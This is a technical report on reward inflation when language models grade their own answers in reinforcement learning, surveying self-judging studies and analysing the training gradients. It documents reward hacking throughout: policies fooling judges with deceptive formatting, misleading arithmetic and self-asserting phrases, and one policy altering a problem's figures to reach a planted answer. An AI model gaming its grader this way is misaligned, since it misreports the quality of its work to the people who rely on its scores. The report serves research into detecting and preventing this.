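# Reward inflation when a language model grades its own outputs in reinforcement learning

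## How a model comes to grade its own training answers

Reward inflation occurs when the score used to train a language model rises while the model's answers get no better, or get worse. Self-judging, in which a language model grades the answers it learns from, can fail this way because nothing in the procedure checks the grades against the truth. The model being trained is called the policy when it writes answers. A judge is a language model that approves, rejects or scores an answer; many papers call it a verifier. An outside label is a verdict from a source the model does not control, such as an answer key, a test suite or a person.

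### Training on scores

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning takes a model that already writes fluent text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training program draws a prompt, such as a school maths problem, and the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. A scorer gives each answer a number, the reward. To get each answer's advantage, the program subtracts a baseline from its reward, often the group's average reward. It then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A run repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps.

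The scorer is the only part of this loop that evaluates the quality of an answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model "learns to become more like the answers marked as correct". If the scorer gives a wrong answer a high reward, the update reinforces it exactly as it would a right one.

A common version of the loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question (64 in that work), and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

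$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a judge approves one answer out of four, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the approved answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If the judge approves all four, or none, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model then learns nothing from that question, except through a penalty term that keeps the policy near a reference copy. GRPO therefore depends on the judge's ability to tell the answers in a group apart.

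Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not use numerical advantages. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. They call the algorithm "RL-free", although it optimizes the same objective as the reward-based methods. In the original form, people choose the preferred answers and the set of pairs stays fixed. An iterative form builds new pairs in each round from answers written by the current policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes this form as on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current output. Self-judging with DPO uses the iterative form, so it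 is exposed to much the same feedback as GRPO.

### Where outside labels run out

When a maths problem has a known answer, or a program comes with tests, a short piece of code can score the response. Many tasks have neither. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, takes instruction following as its central case. In one of its examples, the response must consist of three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". Many different texts would satisfy these requirements, so there is no reference answer to match, and a response can meet two of them while failing the third. The study uses a checklist reward, in which the judge rules on each requirement separately and the reward is the share it finds satisfied, two thirds in this case.

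In other cases a right answer exists but nobody has written it down. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies scarce labelled data as the bottleneck and gives the examples of private document collections and industrial uses, where many questions have no labelled answer. Writing a program to check answers can also take too much work. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) observes that a person can easily see whether a design for an M4 bolt meets its specification, but would need far longer to write a program that runs every design check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that for open-ended work such as creative writing, human annotation is expensive and policies tend to exploit learned reward models, which are networks that predict human ratings.

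A language model can grade any of these answers with some extra computing. If the policy itself does the grading, the trainer does not need to run a second model. The reliability of the grades depends largely on whether checking an answer is easier for the model than writing one.

Language models took over grading from people in stages. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced them with AI labels for harmlessness. A feedback model, typically a pretrained language model separate from the assistant, read two responses alongside a written principle and picked the less harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on these AI comparisons and the human ones, and used its score as the reward, so the assistant did not grade its own answers during training. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used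 one model both to answer and to grade. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored each out of five, and then trained by DPO on its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The first of three iterations was supervised training on seed examples drawn from human data, and the next two used DPO. Over the three iterations, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%, and a fourth iteration that Yuan and colleagues added later reached 22.97%. They also reported that the model became a better judge as it trained. A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), ran a variant of the method for four iterations and found no steady improvement in judging: the judge agreed with people 63.04%, 64.14%, 60.23% and 61.48% of the time.

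### Live, frozen and separate judges

Experiments on self-judging differ in which weights they use for grading and whether those weights change during training. Much of the dispute over what causes reward inflation depends on these differences.

A live judge uses the policy's current weights. In the self-judging version of the method that Dash and colleagues study, one model writes a response and then, under a different prompt, rules on each item of the checklist, so every update to the writer also updates the judge. The pass rate, which is the share of the policy's answers that the judge approves, can then rise because the answers have improved or because the judge has become more lenient towards answers of the same quality. In the extreme case, called always-yes collapse, the judge approves almost everything. Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 says about training platforms*, a vendor's blog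 post, reports that DeepSeek also made the policy its own judge for hard-to-verify tasks and used reinforcement learning to train its judging alongside its answers.

A frozen judge keeps the same weights throughout training. Simonds and colleagues used an untouched copy of the starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to grade the copy being trained. They showed the judge only the solution inside designated answer tags, so that the policy could not influence the grade with surrounding commentary. Because a frozen judge's standard doesn't change, a sustained rise in the pass rate must come from a change in the answers, though not necessarily an improvement. The policy may drift towards wrong answers that the judge marks as correct, and a judge copied from the policy probably makes many of the same mistakes.

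In Yuan and colleagues' design, the judge stays fixed while it scores one round's answers, and the newly trained model becomes the judge for the next round. Results from such a design do not clearly show whether the judge has become more lenient or the answers more persuasive, unless the old judge also grades the new answers.

A separate judge is a different model from the one being trained. Dash and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter policy using two larger open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, as judges. This is not strictly self-judging, but it is a useful comparison because if the reward inflates in the same way under a separate judge, shared weights cannot be the whole explanation. Some systems combine several arrangements. In *EvoRubric* (2026), the policy writes both answers and grading criteria, a frozen copy of the starting policy screens the criteria, and another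 frozen model scores the answers.

A model can also grade its own answers without a judge. Under a majority-vote reward, the policy answers the same question many times, and the answers that match the most common result earn the reward. Tan and colleagues distinguish such agreement rewards from judge verdicts and from confidence rewards, which are based on statistics of the policy's certainty. Agreement and confidence can both be high when the model is wrong.

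### What a rising pass rate can hide

Every answer that the judge approves is either right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of the policy's answers that are right by an outside label. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge approves, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it approves. Adding up the approvals gives an identity:

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{FPR}$$

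Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this decomposition to analyse judges under training, and defines the judge–truth gap as the pass rate minus the accuracy. In these terms, reward inflation is a rise in the pass rate without a matching rise in accuracy.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 50 are right. Early in training, the judge approves 48 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Later, it still approves 48 right answers, but the number of wrong answers it approves has risen to 40.

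| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 50) | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 50) | 10 | 40 |
| True-positive rate | 96% | 96% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 80% |
| Pass rate | 58% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Judge–truth gap | 8 points | 38 points |

The reward has risen by 30 points, but the policy solves exactly as many problems as before. The reward has also become less useful for training, because a right answer is now only 16 points more likely to be approved than a wrong one, down from 76.

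The training curve shows only that the pass rate rose from 58% to 88%, which could also happen in a run that worked. If the judge still passed 96% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, as it did early in training, a pass rate of 88% would mean $0.96a + 0.20(1-a) = 0.88$, where $a$ is the policy's accuracy. This gives $a \approx 0.89$, so the curve fits a policy that improved from 50% to about 89% accuracy just as well as it fits one that learned nothing. The pass rate alone cannot distinguish the two because it depends on three unknowns: the policy's accuracy and the judge's pass rates for correct and incorrect answers. Averaging several verdicts from the judge makes the pass rate less noisy but does not reduce the systematic errors.

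Measuring the model's accuracy requires labels from an outside source. Comparing these labels with the judge's verdicts on a sample of answers shows how often the judge passes wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Both rates are useful because the gap between pass rate and accuracy can mislead on its own. The pass rate also rises with no gain in accuracy when the judge stops rejecting right answers, but that change makes the reward match correctness more closely.

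The label has to stay out of both the judge's prompt and the reward. A judge that could see the answer key would have a different and easier task, and a reward that included the label would no longer test the effect of self-judging alone. Zhou ran such a check on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote answers, judged them, and trained by DPO on the resulting pairs. Over the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy by the hidden answer key went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so the final gap of about 74 points shows how far the pass rate can exceed accuracy but is weak evidence of the typical gap.

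The timing of the check also matters. Simonds and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and compared the frozen judge's verdicts with those of a program that does the arithmetic. They tried four wordings of the judge's prompt. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly every wrong answer under all four, so a single audit at that stage would have found no problem with any of them. Later, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted under the three less explicit wordings, and the reward diverged from the program's verdicts. Under the most explicit wording, the judge remained reliable, and the policy improved by about 20%, similar to its gain when the program supplied the reward.

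Audits sometimes find no reward inflation at the end of a run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a frozen reward that estimated each answer's probability of being correct, and checked all 25,600 answers the policy wrote in each run against a hidden answer key. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

Errors in outside labels can look like reward inflation. When Simonds and colleagues moved on to integration problems, their checking program required a particular computer syntax and failed some correct solutions that were badly formatted. The judge approved some of these solutions, and those approvals were counted as false positives. For the final results on a university integration contest, they graded the answers by hand.

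Reward inflation is harder to measure on open-ended tasks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that people preferred the trained model's creative writing to the base model's in 70.5% of comparisons. That is good evidence that quality rose, but it can't be used to compute a false-positive rate, because a preference between two stories doesn't show whether either one is right or wrong. The clearest measurements of reward inflation therefore come from tasks with exact checks, such as arithmetic or rule-checked instructions, where a trainer could have used the check itself as the reward. We can only infer from them how much inflation to expect on essays or engineering designs, where people most want models to grade themselves.

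## The case for letting a model train on its own verdicts

Some tasks, such as writing essays and producing engineering designs, have no answer key. Supporters of self-judging argue that a model can often recognise a right answer that it could not reliably produce, so its verdicts are worth training on even if some are wrong. They add that in many fields no other reward is practical.

### Checking is often easier than solving

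Many problems take much longer to solve than to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid means trying many candidates against the rules, but checking a full grid is trivial. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking whether it works takes little time.

Countdown, the number puzzle in the experiments of Simonds and colleagues, is also easier to check than to solve. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. There are 7,680 ways to write an expression using all four numbers (24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), and more that leave some numbers out. Checking a proposed solution takes at most three steps of arithmetic and a look at the list of numbers.

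Simonds and colleagues call this difference the generator–verifier gap, and they want to use it to train models on tasks that nobody has had time to turn into scored exercises. For instance, an agent could learn to use a web browser by practising on ordinary websites while a language model judges whether it has finished the job. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes such a system, in which the judge reads the instruction and a screenshot of the final state. A model can also invent practice problems, which have no answer key, and grade its own attempts. The trainer can widen the gap by giving the judge tools that the policy lacks, such as the ability to run code.

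A good enough judge can also reward a right answer that the policy reaches only once in ten attempts, so self-judging can make that answer more frequent. A majority-vote reward would instead go to whichever answer the policy gives most often, even when that answer is wrong.

*Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (2023) gave an early version of the argument for language models, using a frozen copy of the policy to rate the policy's answers. It argues that judging is easier than writing because a judge works with text that already has structure and meaning, while a writer has to create fluent, coherent and relevant text from scratch. This argument is stronger for prose than for arithmetic, where a fluent wrong solution has as much structure as a right one and the judge still has to find the mistake.

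A model can be bad at checking answers even when the task is easy to check. A short program verifies a sudoku grid perfectly, but a language model reading the same grid may miss a repeated digit. Word problems have no such short check. The judge has to follow the reasoning line by line or solve the problem again, and if it makes the same mistake as the policy, it will approve the wrong answer. The argument is therefore stronger for Countdown than for school word problems.

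*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) presents a mathematical model of this idea in which the gap between a language model's ability to check answers and its ability to solve problems drives improvement. As the gap shrinks, learning slows, and it may stop before the gap reaches zero. In experiments with small Phi and Llama models, mainly on maths problems, Phi-4-mini became more accurate and less uncertain during self-improvement. If the theory is right, the gains from self-judging will eventually level off even if the judge never overrates an answer.

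People also still play a part in training described as "without human supervision". The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many models trained to judge without labelled preferences still depend on supervised starting data, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed. The wording of the judge's prompt matters a great deal in the Countdown experiments.

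### Why imperfect verdicts can still teach

A judge that makes mistakes can still push the policy in the right direction on average. Write $a$ for the policy's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. If approval earns 1 and rejection 0, the average reward is the pass rate, $at + (1-a)f$. Subtracting this baseline gives the average advantage of each kind of answer, before any division by the standard deviation:

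$$\text{right answers: } (1-a)(t-f) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong answers: } -a(t-f)$$

Both expressions have the correct sign whenever $t$ is larger than $f$, meaning the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones. The difference $t - f$ is 1 for a perfect judge. It is 0.8 for a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and approves 10% of wrong ones, so the training signal keeps 80% of its strength.

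Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on simple integration problems with known solutions, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The judge wrongly approved about 10% of wrong solutions and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones, yet the policy improved on both its training problems and a separate test set. Part of the measured improvement was in formatting. The starting model scored low on the test mainly because it wrote its answers in the wrong syntax, and its accuracy was 54% once the researchers allowed for this. The rate of wrong approvals rose gradually during the run, while the rate of wrong rejections stayed fairly constant.

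*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* argues that a grader's wrong approvals reinforce bad behaviour, while its wrong rejections mainly make rewards rarer and learning slower. The paper's training method estimates both error rates for each operating system and uses them to correct the reward.

The calculation above also treats all wrong answers alike. A judge that approves 10% of wrong answers may be making scattered mistakes, or it may approve one kind of wrong answer every time. In the second case, that kind of answer earns the same reward as a right one and the policy can learn to produce more of it, so $f$ may not stay at 10%.

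### Countdown and the Integration Bee

In the Countdown experiments, which used one model and one task, the policy learned to exploit three of the four judge prompts but not the most explicit one. Simonds and colleagues had revised the prompts step by step to reduce wrong approvals. Under the most explicit prompt, which produced the gain of about 20% in the May 2025 version, the policy's answers grew longer at about the same rate as when a checking program supplied the reward. The researchers attribute the longer answers to the model learning to search through possibilities before answering.

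Simonds and colleagues describe the exploits as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. The judge saw only the text inside the answer tags, so the deception must have been in the proposed solution. In an invented example, a judge that checks only the stated total would approve "(7 × 3) − 5 + 2 = 19", although the expression equals 18.

The interpretation of these failures depends on whether the judge was frozen. The paper's methods section states that the judge stayed fixed throughout training and makes no exception for Countdown. In the integration experiments, the judge was the original Qwen 2.5 7B. The Countdown results describe a single model acting as both generator and verifier, which could mean that the verifier was either a saved copy or the live policy. The judge was probably frozen, in which case wrong approvals increased because the policy learned to exploit weaknesses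 the judge already had.

The success of the most explicit prompt is also weaker evidence for label-free training than it first appears. The researchers could tell that this prompt was safe because a program checked every answer. Without that program, a trainer would have had no clear way to choose among the four prompts.

Simonds and colleagues then tried a harder task, the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest in solving integrals. The exam has 20 problems, and most entrants score between 15% and 30%. Qwen 2.5 7B generated about 9,000 practice problems by varying the originals, solved them, and trained on the verdicts of its frozen copy. It reached 43% on the exam, an 8% improvement over the starting model. This effectively tied OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 42%, because one percentage point is only a fifth of a problem. The policy then stopped improving.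 The researchers think the fixed judge had become the bottleneck and suggest training it alongside the policy.

In another run, they used GPT-4o to judge a different 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. This policy started at 50% on the exam, which made it better at integration than its judge, and rose to 67%. The score was still climbing when the researchers stopped because of the cost of calling GPT-4o. This is the best evidence in the work that a model can usefully grade answers it could not have written, although the policy was not judging itself. GPT-4o was also much harder to fool than the small Qwen judge and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether judges will keep this advantage as policies also become more capable, because a stronger policy may be better at finding exploits.

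### A reward from the probability of "Yes"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a more graded reward than approval or rejection. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the school word problems of GSM8K. For each problem the policy wrote six solutions, each ending with a number in a box. The judge, which in the main experiment was the live policy, then read the problem, the full solution, the number from the box, and the question "Is the answer correct?" It did not write out any reasoning. The training program simply read off the probability that the judge's next output would be "Yes", and used the logarithm of that probability as the reward:

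$$r_i = \log p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem}, \text{solution}_i, \text{question}), \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward of the six solutions. Rentschler and Roberts left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty.

A probability of 99% gives a reward of about −0.01, 50% gives −0.69 and 1% gives −4.61. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 1% to 2% adds as much reward as going from 50% to 100%. The policy can therefore learn from a group of six solutions even when the judge would reject all of them, whereas yes-or-no verdicts would give each one an advantage of zero. The logarithmic scale also rewards the policy for making a wrong solution look slightly less wrong.

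The self-judging policy's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% early in training. Rentschler and Roberts compared this run with one that used the same settings but rewarded the policy for matching the true answer. Across six trials, the two learning curves stayed close together, although the self-judging policy never had access to a true answer.

Most of that rise probably drew on mathematical skill the model already had. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a GSM8K score of 87.79% for Qwen3-4B-Base, measured by its makers before any of this training. The 30% starting point therefore probably reflects the prompt and the required answer format, and much of the gain would have come from the policy learning to work through the steps and put a bare integer in the box. The judge could easily reward this, because its prompt included the boxed number and an instruction to mark an answer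 incorrect if bad formatting made it impossible to find. Both runs began from the same low score, so the comparison with true-answer training still holds. It shows that self-judging can bring out a model's existing ability about as fast as training on true answers can.

Gains in Qwen models also call for caution because some researchers have found that even random or incorrect rewards can raise Qwen2.5 models' scores on standard maths benchmarks, while Llama models gain little or nothing. Rentschler and Roberts compared their method with true-answer training but not with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of the GSM8K gain depended on the content of the verdicts. The Countdown results are less open to this objection. Three of the four prompts led to poor final scores on that task, so the content of the reward clearly mattered.

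Rentschler and Roberts also varied the models. With a frozen Qwen3-4B-Base as the judge, they trained five policies, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Llama, SmolLM and Gemma families, and final accuracy differed widely. It differed less when they kept Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy and changed the judge. They take this as support for the view that checking is easier than solving, so a model that performs poorly as a policy may still be an adequate judge. However, accuracy under two of the frozen judges, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, peaked and then declined.

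In the same experiments, a live Qwen3 judge and a frozen copy of it gave nearly the same results. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that training the policy had little effect on its ability to judge, though live and frozen judges can also behave alike for other reasons. The result suggests that the integration policy would not have kept improving even if its judge had been training too, although GSM8K may be too easy for a better judge to make a difference.

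Together, the two studies are good evidence that self-judging produces real gains early in training on tasks where a model can check answers fairly well. That may be enough for a trainer who has practice problems without answers and needs only a modest improvement.

### What happened when training continued

Rentschler and Roberts then repeated the live-judge experiment and kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. When they read the policy's solutions, they found that the reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Some solutions repeated the final answer many times. Others contained stock phrases asserting that the answer was correct, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers compare the judge's response to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey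 respondents to agree with whatever statement they read.

One example concerns a restaurant that delivers free on orders of at least \$18. A customer has ordered two burgers at \$3.20 each, two portions of fries at \$1.90 each and two milkshakes at \$2.40 each. The total is \$15, so the customer needs to spend \$3 more. The policy gave the answer 12 before doing any working, then wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12" and boxed 12 as its final answer. A judge that redid the sum would have rejected this answer.

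This judge read the whole solution, including any remarks the policy made about its own correctness. Hiding those remarks may remove one cause of wrong approvals, but the Countdown exploits show that others remain.

Rentschler and Roberts point out that a trainer can avoid the collapse by stopping in time, but they decided when to stop by tracking accuracy against true answers. The judge's own reward does not show when to stop. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same difficulty in medical and science tasks. In all four of its runs, the training judge's reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint. With weak judges, that reward was still rising after a separate consensus reward had peaked and begun to fall.

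Rentschler and Roberts tried two remedies. The first set the reward to the average log-probability of "Yes" across four judges: the live policy and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. This reward rose more smoothly than a single judge's, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned templates for wrong solutions that most of the judges scored as correct.

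This failure is stronger evidence of shared weaknesses than a majority vote's failure would be, because averaging logarithms gives a dissenting judge considerable influence. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the panel's reward is about −1.16, the same as if all four had put it at 31%. A single judge could therefore have sharply lowered a wrong solution's reward by giving "Yes" a very low probability. However, the panel was weak, since most of its members were small and SmolLM3 had already misled the policy when it judged alone. The experiment shows that these four judges shared exploitable weaknesses, but leaves open whether a panel of stronger models would too.

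The second remedy worked. It added the true answer to the judge's prompt on a random fraction of the training problems, so for those problems the judge only had to compare the solution's numerical answer with the true one. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended run when 10% of problems included the true answer, and slipped only slightly when 1% did. Since each batch contained 96 prompts, 1% is about one labelled problem per update.

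Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the labelled problems anchor the judge's idea of correctness. Another possible explanation lies in their reward formula. Once the judge approves nearly everything, the rewards within an unlabelled group barely differ. Probabilities of 98% and 99%, for example, are only 0.01 apart on the logarithmic scale. On a labelled problem, a judge given the true answer might assign 99% to a right solution and 1% to a wrong one, a difference of about 4.6, or some 450 times larger. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages keep that full difference, so one labelled problem could outweigh many unlabelled ones. If this is the reason, the same 1% of labels might help less under standard GRPO, which rescales the rewards in every group.

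In either case, the stable runs no longer relied on the model's verdicts alone. They show that a trainer can get by with very few outside labels on GSM8K, which helps only trainers who can obtain those labels.

### Questions other than correctness

Supporters of self-judging also value it because a judge can assess qualities that an answer key doesn't cover. In Rentschler and Roberts's method, a person writes a "meta-question" that the judge applies to every problem in a dataset. In one run they added a second question, whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, and included the character count in the judge's prompt. The policy's solutions became nearly half as long, with no significant loss of accuracy. This is a modest test, because a program could have checked the length directly.

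Answer keys can encourage a policy to argue for a supplied answer instead of solving the problem, and another experiment tested for this fault. During training, the researchers gave the policy the true answer along with each problem. At test time, they gave it a random wrong answer instead. Policies trained on true-answer rewards, or on the question "Is the answer correct?", tended to argue for the wrong answer. In one problem, a program had 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third, for a total of 366. The prompt stated that the correct answer was 540. The policy calculated 366, rejected it as wrong, and changed the third month's figure to 300 so that the total came to 540.

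A third policy was trained with a different grading question, whether the reasoning led logically to an answer, even an incorrect one. It resisted the planted numbers and reached over 80% accuracy in the test. The self-judged reward did better than the true labels here because the labels checked only the final number, which a policy could copy. This is the strongest evidence in the study that self-judging can be more than an inexpensive substitute for an answer key. The researchers could confirm the result only because they knew the real answers to the test problems.

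Their last experiment moved from maths to reading comprehension. They trained two policies from Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 questions from eight datasets. The first received a reward for matching the labelled answer, and the second received that reward plus the live judge's verdict on whether the passage supported the answer. They then tested both on new questions of the same kinds and on FaithEval-Counterfactual, a benchmark in which the passage contradicts common knowledge and the model should follow the passage.

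| Accuracy | Starting model | Labels only | Labels and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the eight datasets | 32.8% | 62.1% | 57.0% |
| DROP, one of the eight | 33.3% | 50.7% | 24.2% |
| FaithEval-Counterfactual | 28.2% | 61.8% | 70.4% |

Adding the judge raised the FaithEval score by almost nine points, although neither policy had trained on that benchmark. It also lowered the average on the original datasets by about five points. Most of that loss came from DROP, where the policy ended up worse than the untrained model. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on facts in the passage, and a judge that checks whether the passage directly supports an answer may have discouraged these calculations. This is only a guess, given 100 test questions per dataset and no further analysis.

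Rentschler and Roberts present this as a step beyond verifiable tasks, but half of the reward still came from matching the known answer, and one of the judge's three questions also included that answer. They describe their method as a complement to verifiable rewards rather than a replacement. Simonds and colleagues suggest bolt designs and computer use as future applications but ran their experiments on arithmetic and integrals. Neither study trained a policy purely on its own verdicts for a task where no one could check the answers.

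## The view that shared weights cause the inflation

Rentschler and Roberts's long self-judging run, which ended with high rewards and low accuracy, used a live judge. One explanation for such a collapse, which Dash and colleagues argue for in their study of instruction following, is that the judge becomes more lenient. A policy trained against a separate judge can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge already scores highly. When the policy and the judge share weights, the reward can also rise because the judge gives higher scores to answers the policy was already writing. Dash and colleagues conclude that "ordinary policy optimization has no reason to prefer task improvement over reward inflation".

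Whether Dash and colleagues are right depends on what the training algorithm computes. The formulas for checking this are standard, but their paper does not work through them. This report applies them to the language-model experiments below, and that analysis is original rather than a published finding.

### Two ways to raise the same reward

Write $\theta$ for the weights that the policy and the judge share, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the judge's score of that answer. The expected reward on a prompt is a sum over all possible answers:

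$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\theta(x,y)$$

The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. Both factors in the sum depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, each term can be written as an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]}_{\text{answer term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla r_\theta(x,y) \,\right]}_{\text{judge term}}$$

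The answer term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge term raises the scores of the answers the policy already gives, whether right or wrong. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula for rewards that depend on the policy's own weights, and credits the general result to a 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues.

The judge term is a concern because a weak policy can gain more reward from a more lenient judge than from better answers. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and its judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The pass rate is 42%. If accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, the pass rate becomes 48%. If the judge instead approves 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers, the pass rate becomes 50%. The difference grows as the judge becomes more lenient, and once it approves 90% of wrong answers, extra accuracy adds nothing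 to the reward. How much a real update changes accuracy and leniency depends on the network, but making "yes" more likely everywhere is probably easier than learning to solve harder problems.

The judge term can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues train language models to predict numerical quality scores, using examples with known correct scores. Their reward is highest when the prediction matches the correct score, so the judge term moves the model's predictions towards it. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, the correlation between predicted and correct scores was 8.4 points higher than with supervised training. Self-judging has no correct score for comparison, so the judge term can only raise scores.

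### What GRPO leaves out

GRPO computes the answer term of the gradient and omits the judge term, even when the judge and the policy are the same network. Dash and colleagues' argument would be sound if self-judging followed the full gradient. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual derivation of policy-gradient training assumes $\nabla r = 0$, meaning that the reward does not depend on the policy's weights. GRPO inherits this assumption. The training program converts the judge's verdicts into advantages and uses them as fixed multipliers on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

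In Dash and colleagues' method, the judge writes "yes" or "no" and the program converts it to 1 or 0, so there is nothing to differentiate. Rentschler and Roberts use the log-probability of "Yes", which is differentiable, but they treat it as a constant when they update the policy. DPO also omits the judge term, because the judge's scores only determine which answer in a pair is labeled preferred.

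Uniform leniency also has no effect on GRPO's updates. If the judge adds the same amount to every score in a group, the reward curve rises, but subtracting the group's average removes the added amount, so the advantages stay the same.

Some earlier work on AI safety proposed a similar omission as a deliberate safeguard. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) considers an agent that can gain reward by altering its own reward function. It proposes that the agent simulate the likely results of different policies and evaluate them with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by making its future reward function more generous. GRPO has some of the same protection, though it wasn't designed for this purpose. The current judge determines the reward for each answer, and an update gets no credit for making the next judge more generous.

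This protection removes the direct pressure on the judge, but the judge can still loosen in two ways. One is training on the verdicts themselves. A verdict $v$ is text that the shared model writes, so if $r_\theta$ is the probability of a "yes", its gradient is

$$\nabla r_\theta(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\, \mathbf{1}[v = \text{yes}] \; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y) \,\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = \text{yes}]$ is 1 for a "yes" and 0 otherwise. This is the ordinary policy-gradient update for a piece of text that earns 1 when it is "yes". A program that trains on the verdict's words and rewards them for approval therefore restores the judge term. It could happen by oversight, if a model writes its answer and grade in one continuous output and the program trains on all of it. Training on verdicts is not dangerous in itself, because a verdict that earns its reward by matching an outside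 label teaches the judge to be accurate.

The judge can also loosen as a side effect of training on answers. If $g$ is the answer-term update and $\eta$ the size of the training step, the judge's score for some fixed answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta r(x',y') \approx \eta \; \nabla r_\theta(x',y') \cdot g$$

The dot product is positive if the update that favours high-scoring answers happens to raise this score too, and negative if it lowers it. GRPO's objective does not favour a positive sign. Chen and Pan (2026) argue in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* that a shared judge in an image generator likewise changes at every step, although no gradient pushes it to give higher scores.

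Shared weights could still tend to shift the judge's answers in one direction. In Rentschler and Roberts's long run, the policy learned to write solutions that assert their own correctness, and a model trained to write such assertions might also become more likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. Testing this conjecture requires measuring the judge.

### A model that sets its own grade

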